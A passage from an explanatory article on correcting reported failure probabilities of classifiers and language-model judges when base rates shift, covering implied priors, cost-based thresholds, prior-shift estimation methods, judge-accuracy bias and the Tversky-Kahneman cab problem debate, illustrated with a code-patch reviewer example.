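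Zhao and colleagues did the equivalent for their wildfire forecasts. Fires started in 33.9% of the cases, far more often than in nature, because the dataset kept only two cases without a fire for each case with one. The prompts didn't mention this. For each model, they found the constant that brought its average reported probability to 33.9% and computed the prior it implied. The results for four of the models with the basic prompt are below, where calibration error is the average gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies.

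| Model | Implied prior | Calibration error as reported | Calibration error after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | .083 | .222 | .067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .036 | .169 | .097 |
| Qwen3-VL | .734 | .326 | .087 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .030 | .218 | .197 |

The low priors of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are roughly what one would expect of forecasters who know that large fires are rare. Qwen3-VL's prior is hard to explain that way. Correcting the reports by a single constant removed most of the calibration error for Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL but very little for Llama 4 Maverick, whose reports were wrong in some other way. The correction was fitted to the same cases used to measure its success, so that success is somewhat overstated. The dataset's fire-free cases were also chosen partly by location, so the base rate was not the only thing that changed. Zhao and colleagues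 also warn that the implied prior need not describe what a model believes. The constant absorbs anything that pushes all the reports in the same direction, including a general reluctance to raise alarms.

An unstated prior probably depends on both the judge and the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues reworded the wildfire prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 went from predicting a fire in 21.5% of cases to predicting one in 1.0%, but it ranked the cases in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of .91). A fall in the unstated prior would produce this pattern. If that is the explanation, a team has to estimate the prior again whenever it edits the prompt.

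To check whether a constant is enough, one can let the fit include a multiplier as well:

log-odds of failure = a + b × reported log-odds.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies this model to people's judgements of whether a cell is of a certain type. A b of 1 means the reports are wrong by a constant at most, and a b below 1 means they are too extreme. If b clearly differs from 1, the judge has no single unstated prior, because the base rate that would make its reports right varies from report to report. The remedy is to use the fitted a and b to calibrate the reports to the labelled sample, and then use that sample's failure rate as the old prior.

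### Base rates and error costs

A probability of failure doesn't by itself settle whether to block a patch. That also depends on what the two possible mistakes cost: a false alarm, which blocks a patch that would have passed, and a miss, which lets through a patch that fails. If the probability of failure is p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and accepting has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p is above

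threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, each compared with making the right decision, the decision threshold is .50. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is .10.

Elkan gives the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a payment of $1,000, wrongly refusing costs $40 more than the right decision, and wrongly approving costs $1,020 more. The bank should therefore refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above about .04, even when the payment is very probably legitimate.

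A change in the base rate can have the same effect on decisions as a change in how serious each mistake is. Suppose the two mistakes are equally serious and the base rate falls from .50 to .10. The team can either correct each probability and keep the threshold at .50, or leave the probabilities alone and raise the threshold to .90. Both policies block the same patches, because the corrected odds are the old odds divided by nine, so they exceed 1 exactly when the old odds exceed 9, which is a probability of .90. In the example they block none, since even a flagged patch fails with probability .31. This is the right decision, because blocking the 260 flagged patches would stop 80 failures but cause 180 false alarms.

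The team should also raise the threshold to .90 if the base rate had stayed at .50 but false alarms had become nine times as harmful as misses. Someone who sees only which patches the team blocks therefore can't tell whether failures became rarer or false alarms became more harmful.

Correcting the number matters even if the decisions come out the same, because the .90 threshold works only for someone who knows the base rate has changed and weighs errors the same way. Another team, for which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, would apply its threshold of .10 to the uncorrected reports of .80 and .20 and block every patch. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the loss would be 900 per 1,000 patches. With the corrected reports of .31 and .027, the team would block only the flagged patches, and the loss would be 360. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores,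 Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for calibrated scores in medicine, because they let clinicians adapt their decisions when circumstances differ from what a model's developer assumed.

People also use probabilities to forecast totals and combine evidence. A manager who multiplies 260 flagged patches by .80 will plan for 208 failures when there will be 80. If a second, independent reviewer of the same quality also flags a patch, its probability of failure rises from .31 to .64. Starting from the uncorrected .80 would give .94.

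For the same reason, the relative harm of misses and false alarms should change the threshold, not the reported probability. Suppose a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and a reviewer multiplies its odds by nine to account for this. Its correct reports of .31 and .027 go back to .80 and .20. The team then applies its threshold of .10, which already accounts for the difference in harm, and again blocks everything.

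Developers can build the same confusion into a model during training. Elkan showed that changing the number of training examples in one class can have the same effect as changing the decision threshold. For example, multiplying the number of passing examples by nine makes a threshold of .50 act as a threshold of .90 did before. Elkan nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and using the resulting probabilities to make decisions. The ovarian cancer models of van den Goorbergh and colleagues illustrate the danger of rebalancing the data instead.

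## Estimating a new base rate from unlabelled cases

Correcting a reported probability requires the new base rate, which is often unknown. The team that switched to a better code generator may have the reviewer's flags for thousands of new patches but no test results. If the change is a prior-probability shift, the team can estimate the new failure rate from the flags alone and use it to correct each reported probability.

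### Working back from the flag rate

The reviewer flags some failing patches correctly and some passing patches by mistake, so

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate).

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a flag rate of .26 and a sensitivity and specificity of .80, the new base rate is (.26 + .80 − 1)/.60 = .10. The flag rate would be 20% if no patches failed and 80% if all of them did. The observed 26% is a tenth of the way from 20% to 80%, so a tenth of the patches fail.

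Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. Saerens and colleagues describe the version for any number of classes. This version starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to cases of each true class, and solves one equation per class.

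The error rates should come from labelled cases that the reviewer was not trained on. Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are both .90 on its training data but really .80. The formula then gives (.26 + .90 − 1)/.80 = .20, twice the true failure rate of .10.

The division also magnifies sampling error. The table shows the estimate's standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) when 10% of patches fail, the team has 500 patches, and it knows the reviewer's error rates exactly.

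| Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Expected flag rate | Standard error of the estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .95 | .90 | .14 | .017 |
| .80 | .80 | .60 | .26 | .033 |
| .545 | .650 | .195 | .37 | .11 |
| .52 | .52 | .04 | .48 | .56 |

The third row has the error rates of the warning model that Kudum and colleagues used, and its standard error is larger than the base rate. When sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the reviewer flags failing and passing patches equally often. The flag rate then doesn't depend on the failure rate, and the formula divides by zero.

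The formula can also give impossible answers. Sipka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has the patch reviewer's error rates and flags every case in a sample. The estimated base rate is then 4/3. They instead choose, from the possible base rates, the one that makes the observed verdicts most probable. With two classes, this amounts to replacing estimates above 1 with 1 and estimates below 0 with 0.

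With many classes, the remedy matters more. Sipka and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with some much more common than others, and tested it on equal numbers of each. Without any correction, it was right 34.3% of the time. Correcting with base rates from the plain formula reduced this to 19.0%, while their remedy gave 33.6%, still slightly below the uncorrected result. A version that used the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted classes reached 35.9%, compared with 37.3% when correcting with the true base rates.

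### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues devised another method, which uses the reported probabilities directly and doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. It relies on the fact that correctly adjusted reports must average out to the new base rate. The adjustment depends on the base rate and the base rate depends on the adjusted reports, so the method alternates between them:

1. Take the old base rate as the first estimate of the new one.
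2. Correct every original report from the old base rate to the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected reports. This average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the patch example, the first round leaves the reports at .80 and .20. With 26% of patches flagged, they average .356, which is the first estimate of the new base rate. Correcting the original reports for that base rate gives .69 and .12, which average .269. The next estimates are .217, .185 and .163, and the tenth is .119. The process settles at .10, because the reports corrected for that base rate are .308 and .027, which also average .10. Stopping after the first round would give .356, the failure rate under covariate shift.

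This is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a model when some data are missing, in this case the test results. No round makes the observed evidence less probable under the model. Saerens and colleagues warn that the method might in principle stop at a local maximum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. That shouldn't be a problem when only the base rate is unknown, because the log probability of the data is then a concave function of the base rate, with no lesser peaks.

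Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on an artificial dataset with two overlapping classes. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with base rates from 10% to 90%. The results below are averages over ten runs.

| True base rate | Estimate by expectation-maximisation | Estimate from the confusion matrix | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after expectation-maximisation | Accuracy with the true base rate |
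|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods pulled the estimates towards the training data's 50%, and the confusion matrix did so more. A likely reason is that Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where they would look too low. The difference hardly affected decisions. When the true base rate was 10%, correcting with the confusion-matrix estimate still gave an accuracy of 93.1%. But accuracy depends only on whether each corrected probability is on the right side of .50, so it can miss large errors in the probabilities themselves. If the network reports .80 for a case, for example, the corrected probability is .47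 with a base rate of 18.1%, compared with .31 at the true 10%.

On the three medical datasets, where the true base rate was 20%, expectation-maximisation gave estimates of 24.8% for diabetes, 24.6% for liver disorders and 18.0% for breast cancer. For diabetes, correcting with the estimate gave an accuracy of 76.3%, close to the 78.3% achieved with the true base rate.

### Testing whether the base rate has changed

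Saerens and colleagues also give a test of whether the base rate has changed, since correcting for a change that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy. The test compares the probability of the new evidence under the estimated base rate with its probability under the old one. For a single case, the first divided by the second equals the sum of the weights in the correction formula. This ratio is .52 for a flagged patch, as calculated earlier, and .20 × .10/.50 + .80 × .90/.50 = 1.48 for an unflagged one.

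The test statistic is twice the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. With 260 flagged patches and 740 unflagged ones, it is

2 × (260 ln .52 + 740 ln 1.48) ≈ 240.

If the base rate had not changed, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (one fewer than the number of classes) and exceed 6.6 only 1% of the time. A value of 240 is very strong evidence of some change. With only 20 patches, 5 of them flagged, the statistic would be 5.2, below that threshold. In the artificial data, the test detected a change in all ten runs at every base rate other than 50%, and in none of the ten at 50%.

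The test assumes that the reported probabilities are correct. If the reviewer's reports were all slightly too high, a large enough sample would give a significant result even if the base rate had not changed.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

Expectation-maximisation infers the strength of the evidence from the reported probabilities, so it gets the base rate wrong when a reviewer misstates its confidence. Suppose the overconfident reviewer from the previous section, which reports .95 for flagged patches, reports .05 for unflagged ones, when the right numbers are .80 and .20. With 26% of patches flagged, the method estimates a base rate of .23 instead of .10. It then lowers the .95 only to .85. The right base rate would have lowered it to .68, which is still too high but closer to the true .31.

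Underconfidence can be worse. If the reviewer reports .65 and .35, the method treats it as flagging 35% of passing patches. A flag rate of 26% is below that, so the method estimates a base rate of 0 and corrects every report to 0.

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested how much calibration matters. Their 129,500 runs used classifiers trained to recognise one of 37 topics in Reuters news stories, with base rates for training and testing chosen at random. In some runs they first calibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled outcomes.

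With calibrated scores, expectation-maximisation reduced the error in the estimated class shares by 43.5% on average, compared with counting the classifier's predicted labels. With uncalibrated scores, it increased the error by 72.7%. The effect on the individual probabilities was smaller. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, improved by 33.0% with calibration and worsened by 7.8% without it.

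Even logistic regression, which has a reputation for producing calibrated probabilities, needed the extra step. The method raised the error in the estimated class shares from .005 to .013 without that step, but reduced it from .008 to .002 with it.

The method also got worse as the number of classes grew. With five classes, it increased the error in the estimated shares by 12.7% even for calibrated classifiers, and with 37 classes by 251%. It tended to push many shares to zero. Esuli and colleagues recommend it only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is large enough. Reviewing patches involves only two classes, so calibration is the main concern.

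Expectation-maximisation also needs the old base rate, which is a further difficulty when the judge is a general-purpose language model. The team would first have to estimate the judge's unstated prior from labelled cases. The flag formula needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to relax the demand for calibration and to handle many classes or a continuous stream of cases. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose LEIP in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the cases about which the classifier is most confident. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each case's probabilities with the class shares counted so far and adding its most probable class to the count. Finally, it uses the resulting shares to correct every case and counts the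 classes again. LEIP doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as the most probable class is right after correction.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratios of new to old class shares under a severe shift, with 2,500 labelled cases for calibration.

| Calibration | Confusion matrix (stabilised version) | Expectation-maximisation | LEIP |
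|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature scaling plus a constant for each class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |

The oldest approach was the most accurate with raw scores, but LEIP was best once the scores were well calibrated. LEIP also depends on the classifier's confident predictions being nearly always right. A fifth of the patch reviewer's flags are wrong even at the old base rate, and LEIP would count every flag and return .26 as the new base rate.

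*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) extends expectation-maximisation by adding a starting assumption about the class shares. This in effect adds imaginary cases of each class to the averaging step, and the method estimates from the data how many to add. If the number were fixed, say at one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass, a small sample could no longer drive the estimated failure rate to 0.

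A second version updates the estimate after each new case, which would suit a team that receives patches continuously. On image datasets with many classes, the first version reduced the gap between estimated and true class shares by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods, and the second by up to 12%. Like LEIP, both versions assume that P(X | Y) stays fixed.

### Reporting a rate measured by a language-model judge

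Sometimes the rate is the result that people want, and not just a step towards correcting individual reports. Researchers often use an LLM judge to mark a model's answers and publish the share it accepts as the model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues show how far this can be from the truth. The class of interest here is correct answers, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and specificity is the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. On average, the published figure differs from the true accuracy by

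bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy) − (1 − sensitivity) × true accuracy.

The first term comes from incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and the second from correct answers that it rejects. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With this judge, a model with a true accuracy of .50 appears to have an accuracy of .60, and a model with a true accuracy of .90 appears to have one of .84. An improvement of 40 percentage points therefore appears as 24. The two kinds of error cancel for this judge only when the true accuracy is .75.

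The Rogan–Gladen formula removes this bias if the sensitivity and specificity are known. Usually they are estimates from a limited set of cases with human labels, so the corrected figure is uncertain for two reasons, and an honest interval has to include both. In terms of the patch example, the variance of the estimated failure rate b is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

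where f is the flag rate among n new patches, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of passing and failing patches in the labelled set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.

Suppose the team has 1,000 new patches and has measured the reviewer's error rates on 100 passing and 100 failing labelled patches. The estimated failure rate is .10, plus or minus .13. Ignoring the uncertainty in the error rates would shrink that margin to .045. Since a failure rate can't be negative, the full interval runs from 0 to about .23, and the corrected probability for a flagged patch could be anything from 0 to .54. Having the reviewer read a million more patches would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity on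 the labelled set.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a few cases of each class first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the classes. Their rule would mean labelling almost three passing patches for every failing one. With the same 200 labels, this narrows the interval to plus or minus .11.

In their simulations, intervals around the uncorrected accuracy almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, but the intervals were .18 to .27 wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

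### What the estimates take for granted

Lee and colleagues simulated a common situation, in which the labelled set has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the data being evaluated. They fixed the true accuracy in the test data at .50 and varied it in the labelled data from .25 to .75, while keeping the judge's sensitivity at .90 and specificity at .70 in both. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased throughout, unlike four alternatives.

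One alternative adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the labelled data to the judge's score on the test data. When the labelled accuracy is .25 and the judge's score there is .45, this method subtracts .20 from the test score of .60 and gives .40. Another uses the labelled data to estimate the probability that an accepted answer is correct and the probability that a rejected answer is correct, then applies both to the test data, which gives .32.

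The simulation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, so it can't test whether they do. The second alternative assumes covariate shift and would have been the unbiased one in a simulation of that shift. Lee and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that evaluators usually apply the same judge and prompt to both sets of data, but an unchanged judge can still have different error rates on different cases or for different models. They acknowledge that features such as answer length may affect the judge, and suggest estimating its error rates separately for short and long answers.

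Every estimate in this section assumes prior-probability shift, as does the test for a changed base rate, so their results can't be evidence that such a shift has occurred. If the fall in flags to .26 came from covariate shift instead, the true failure rate would be .356, but the flag formula and expectation-maximisation would both still return .10, and the test would still give 240.

Graded scores allow a partial check of the assumption of prior-probability shift, under which the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for failing and passing patches. A poor fit would be evidence against the assumption, but a good fit would not confirm it, because a covariate shift could produce the same mixture.

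Labels from the new population avoid the problem and may also give a more precise estimate. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to measure a judge's error rates with using them to measure the accuracy directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the first method can be more precise only when both are above about .85, or above about .93 when the true rate is 10%. The patch reviewer's are .80, so the first method would never be more precise for it. If the team ran the tests on 200 new patches chosen at random, it could estimate a failure rate of 10% to within about .04, without assuming anything about the type of shift.

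## Whether a population's base rate bears on the single case

The corrected probability of .31 describes a group: of 260 flagged patches, about 80 fail. A reviewer, however, reports on one patch at a time. If its reported probabilities were right at the old base rate, the case for adjusting them to a new one rests on four premises:

1. The patch is, in effect, a random draw from the population that has the new failure rate.
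2. Failing patches in that population produce each kind of evidence as often as failing patches did before, and the same goes for passing patches.
3. The reported probability does not already take the new failure rate into account.
4. The new failure rate is credible.

If all four premises hold, the reviewer should multiply its reported odds by the ratio of new to old prior odds. The second premise is prior-probability shift, which the next section covers. Much of the argument over the other three has concerned a puzzle about taxis.

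### The cab problem

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) presents roughly this puzzle. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night. The city has two cab companies, Green, with 85% of the cabs, and Blue, with 15%. A witness says that the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

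The prior odds of Blue are 15/85 and the likelihood ratio is .80/.20 = 4, so the posterior odds are 12/17, a probability of .41. Koehler and Shaviro (1990), in *Veridical Verdicts*, get the same answer by counting cases in 100 such accidents. Fifteen involve Blue cabs, and the witness calls 12 of those Blue. The other 85 involve Green cabs, and he calls 17 of those Blue. He is right in 12 of the 29 cases in which he says "Blue". The patch reviewer has the same error rates as the witness, so a flagged patch also has a .41 probability of failing when the base rate is 15%.

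The typical answer is .80. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports that 36% of respondents, mostly applicants to the Hebrew University, gave exactly .80 for a version of the problem, and only about 10% came close to .41. Almost everyone answers .15 when the problem leaves out the witness, so people do understand what the base rate means. Bar-Hillel argues that they consider the base rate irrelevant once there is a witness. In an earlier experiment that Bar-Hillel describes, people chose among three arguments about which information mattered, one of which was correct. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered.

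The witness is right about 80% of the cabs he sees, but that doesn't make him right about 80% of the cabs he calls Blue, so his accuracy alone doesn't make the probability that the cab was Blue .80. In Koehler and Shaviro's count of 100 cabs, he says "Green" 71 times and is right 68 times (96%), and he says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times (41%), which gives 80 correct answers in total.

How much people neglect the base rate depends on the wording of the problem. The table gives the median answers to three versions, all with a calculated answer of .41.

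| Base rate | Evidence about the cab | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the city's cabs are of the colour in question | A witness who is right 80% of the time | .80 |
| 15% of the city's cab accidents involve that colour, and the companies are equally large | The same witness | .60 |
| 15% of the city's cabs are of that colour | The cab had an intercom, as do 80% of cabs of that colour and 20% of the others | .48 |

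Tversky and Kahneman call the accident rate in the second row a causal base rate, because it suggests a reason why a given Green cab is more likely to have an accident, such as reckless drivers. They call the share of cabs in the first row an incidental base rate, because it suggests only that Green is the bigger company. They cite an experiment by Icek Ajzen in which people judged whether a student had passed an exam. People who were told that 75% of the class had passed gave estimates .34 higher than people who were told that 75% had failed. The difference was only .12 when the 75% described a sample that a researcher had deliberately filled with passing or failing students. For the third row, Bar-Hillel suggested that people combine the intercom with the base rate because the intercom is less specific to the accident than a witness is.

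These results don't support the claim that people always ignore base rates. *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviews the literature and concludes that people almost always use them, to a degree that depends on the task. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) discusses a problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Only 12% of Stanford students gave the expected answer, that about 2% of people who test positive have the disease. When the problem used counts of people instead of percentages, 76% did. The new wording also specified that a lottery had picked the people who took the test, which the original had left out.

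### How the case was selected

The lottery matters because it makes the first premise true. Gigerenzer points out that patients are rarely a random sample of the public, since most see a doctor because they have symptoms. If one in 20 of the people doctors test has the disease, a positive result means a probability of about .51, rather than the .02 that follows from the general public's prevalence of one in 1,000.

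Suppose 10% of a team's patches fail, but the team sends the reviewer only those that a colleague doubts, and 40% of those fail. If the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are .80 in that group too, a patch it flags fails with probability .73. A reviewer that used the 10% base rate would report .31.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen raised a similar objection to the cab problem. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), he denied that such experiments show people to be irrational. According to Koehler and Shaviro, Cohen went on to argue that the colours of all the cabs in the city would matter, at best, if the question were about a cab someone had seen somewhere. The question is about a cab in an accident, and a colour's share of the cabs doesn't determine its share of the accidents.

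Cohen is right about that, because the prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15/85 multiplied by the accident risk of a Blue cab relative to a Green one. A correspondent quoted in *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* asks whether the problem needs a separate prior for that risk. It does, and the answer of .41 assumes that the risks are equal. If a Blue cab were twice as likely to have an accident, the answer would be .59. It would be .80 only if a Blue cab were 5.7 times as likely to have one.

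Koehler and Shaviro reply that ignoring the proportions of cabs in the city amounts to assuming that the two colours are equally likely to be involved. Without any information about accident risk, they argue, the best guess is that Green cabs have 85% of the accidents. Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, lets jurors depart from the base rate. A juror who has found that small companies hire worse drivers, for example, might start with a probability of Blue somewhat above .15. Bayes' theorem allows this because it combines a prior with evidence regardless of where the prior comes from.

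In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), the philosopher Isaac Levi makes a related distinction between being permitted to set one's probability equal to a base rate and being required to, and criticises Koehler for paying too little attention to it. Okasha (2001), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, argues that later psychologists misread Levi as just trying to excuse people's answers. On Levi's distinction, someone who answers .41 to the original problem has made a permissible assumption, but someone who answers .50 has not necessarily made a mistake. An answer of .80 remains hard to defend, because it requires a large difference in accident risk that nothing in the problem suggests.

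The objection is no longer convincing for versions that give the share of accidents. *Instructions for The Cab Problem*, a classroom exercise by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, even gives the rate for accidents at night. People who give more weight to a causal base rate than to an incidental one may therefore be partly right, because the causal rate describes the population that the case came from. Similarly, in Ajzen's experiment, the researcher's hand-picked sample is a good guide only if the student was part of it. But the median answer of .60 for the accident version is still too high.

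A broader objection is that facts about a group are no basis for judging an individual. Koehler and Shaviro discuss a hypothetical case in which 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides. If nothing distinguishes the prisoners, each is guilty with probability .96, yet many lawyers would refuse to convict any of them on that basis. In Cohen's example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but the organiser sold only 499 tickets. Each spectator is more likely than not to have got in without paying, but it would seem wrong to make them all pay damages.

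Koehler and Shaviro answer that the long run consists of individual cases, so a number that improves accuracy over many verdicts must also be informative about each one. They set aside whether courts have other reasons to refuse such evidence, such as fairness to the defendant. It seems right to separate these questions. A team may decide that it would be unfair to block a patch because its author's colleagues write bad code, but this is a reason to change how the team uses the probability, not to report a different one.

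### Levin's marksman

The philosopher Michael Levin, in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem* (1999), rejects the calculation for a different reason. He argues that "right 80% of the time" ordinarily means that when the witness says "Blue", the cab is Blue 80% of the time. If so, the 80% given in the problem is already the answer, and applying Bayes' theorem to it is a mistake.

Levin supports this with a marksman who hits the bull's-eye with 55% of his shots, in a regiment that averages 20%. Put the .55 where the cab calculation has the witness's .80, and the .20 where it has the share of Blue cabs:

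(.55 × .20) / (.55 × .20 + .45 × .80) = .23.

Levin concludes that a witness's reliability shouldn't depend on the base rate, just as the marksman's accuracy doesn't depend on his regiment's. If it did, the marksman would probably miss, and he could improve his aim by transferring to a better regiment, which is absurd.

Sherry replies that Levin's calculation doesn't give the marksman's chance of a hit, which is his success rate of .55 and needs no calculation. To use .55 in the calculation, Levin has to treat it as the probability that the marksman was the shooter, given that someone in the regiment scored a bull's-eye. That is a different quantity, which depends on how many of the regiment's shots are his.

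The witness's situation is different because he could have been doing either of two tasks, identifying a Blue cab or identifying a Green one. Sherry compares him to a marksman who sometimes shoots from 25 yards and sometimes from 50. The court measured how well the witness does each task, but nobody knows which one he faced on the night. The probability that his report is true depends on how likely each task was, and so on how common each colour is. "Reliability" can mean either this probability or the success rate that the court measured. The success rate should not change with the base rate, as Levin says, but the probability that the report is true should.

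Levin also objects that a witness who is equally reliable with both colours should be equally likely to be right whichever he names, whereas Bayes' theorem gives a probability of .41 that he is right when he says "Blue" and .96 when he says "Green". The witness is equally reliable in the sense that he correctly identifies 80% of Blue cabs and 80% of Green ones. His "Blue" reports are less likely to be right because there are many more Green cabs for him to mistake for Blue ones.

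Levin does have a point about the wording. An early version of the problem, which Sherry quotes, said only that the witness was right in 80% of cases when the court showed him equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. He could have recognised 60% of the Blue cabs and every Green one, in which case his "Blue" reports would always be true, or every Blue cab and 60% of the Green ones, which would make the answer .31. The later version avoids this ambiguity by giving his success rate for each colour.

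Calling a patch reviewer "80% accurate" is just as ambiguous. If it means 80% of the reviewer's flags are correct in the population where the team now uses it, the 80% is already the posterior and should stay as it is. If it means 80% of the flags were correct on a balanced benchmark, the number needs correcting for the new base rate.

### Reference classes

Even when the first premise seems to hold, a case belongs to more than one population. Koehler and Shaviro list several for the cab: cabs in the city, cabs in accidents, cabs in accidents at night, and cabs in accidents at night at the same spot. They conclude that no single base rate is the relevant one, though some are better than others. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

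A patch can be grouped by repository, author or week, among other things. Suppose the failure rate is 10% for all patches in a repository, 30% for those by a certain author and 20% for those submitted this week. If that author submits a patch this week and the reviewer flags it, its probability of failure is .31, .63 or .50, depending on which rate one uses as the prior.

The narrowest class, here this author's patches from this week, fits the case most closely, but it may contain only two or three patches, so its failure rate would be mostly noise. Koehler and Shaviro note the same trade-off between how closely a class fits the case and how many cases it contains.

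Statisticians often compromise by combining the narrow class with a broader one. Suppose a new author has submitted five patches, of which three failed. The team could add 20 imaginary patches that fail at the repository's rate of 10%, which makes five failures in 25, or a prior of .20. The more failure rates differ between authors, the fewer imaginary patches the team should add, so that the author's own record counts for more.

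The team could also combine the separate rates for the author and the week. The repository's odds of failure are 1/9. The author's odds are about 3.9 times that, and this week's are 2.25 times that. Multiplying 1/9 by both factors gives odds of .96, or a prior probability of .49, which a flag then raises to .79. This calculation is valid only if author and week are independent both among failing patches and among passing ones. If this week's rate is high because this author submitted most of the week's patches, the calculation counts the author's effect twice.

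Sometimes none of this will yield a single number. Levi allows for indeterminate probabilities, since the information may support only a range of values. A range can still be enough for a decision. If the team blocks patches above a probability of .10, it should block the flagged patch whether the right number is .31 or .63. With a threshold of .50, it would have to find out more about the patch first.

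### Double counting

The third premise fails when the score already reflects the base rate. Suppose a company trains a reviewer on patches from many repositories, with an overall failure rate of 50%, and includes each repository's recent failure rate as an input. In a repository where 10% of patches fail, the reviewer learns to report .31 for the flagged ones. Someone then adjusts the reports for the difference between the 50% rate in the training data and the repository's 10% rate. This adjustment divides the odds by nine a second time, reducing the .31 to .047. Of 260 flagged patches, the team would now expect 12 to fail, but 80 will.

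The remedy is to set the old prior in the correction formula to the base rate that the score already reflects for cases like the one at hand, which may differ from the base rate of the training data as a whole. Here both the old and the new prior are .10, so nothing needs correcting. If the failure history is out of date and still puts the rate at 30%, the reviewer will report .63 for a flagged patch. The correction should then go from .30 to .10, which gives .31.

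The average reported probability is again a rough check on which base rate the reviewer's reports reflect. Across the repository's patches, it should be about .10 if the reports already reflect the 10% base rate, and .356 if they still reflect 50%.

It is harder to know what a language-model judge's score reflects. The prompt might include comments from earlier reviewers, a history of failed builds or a note that this is the third attempt at the same fix. The judge could use any of these to estimate how often such patches fail. If the prompt also gives a failure rate, the judge has to determine how much that rate adds to the other evidence.

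Terry Connolly makes a more general version of this point in *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996). Experiments on base-rate neglect separate the base rate from the information about the individual case, but the two may not separate so neatly outside the laboratory. Connolly suggests that the fallacy may then be undefined. That suggestion goes too far for the patch reviewer, whose .047 is wrong whether or not the repository's history is called a base rate. But Connolly's point does mean that an experimenter can't conclude that a judge neglected a base rate without knowing whether the judge had already allowed for it.

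### Credibility of the stated rate

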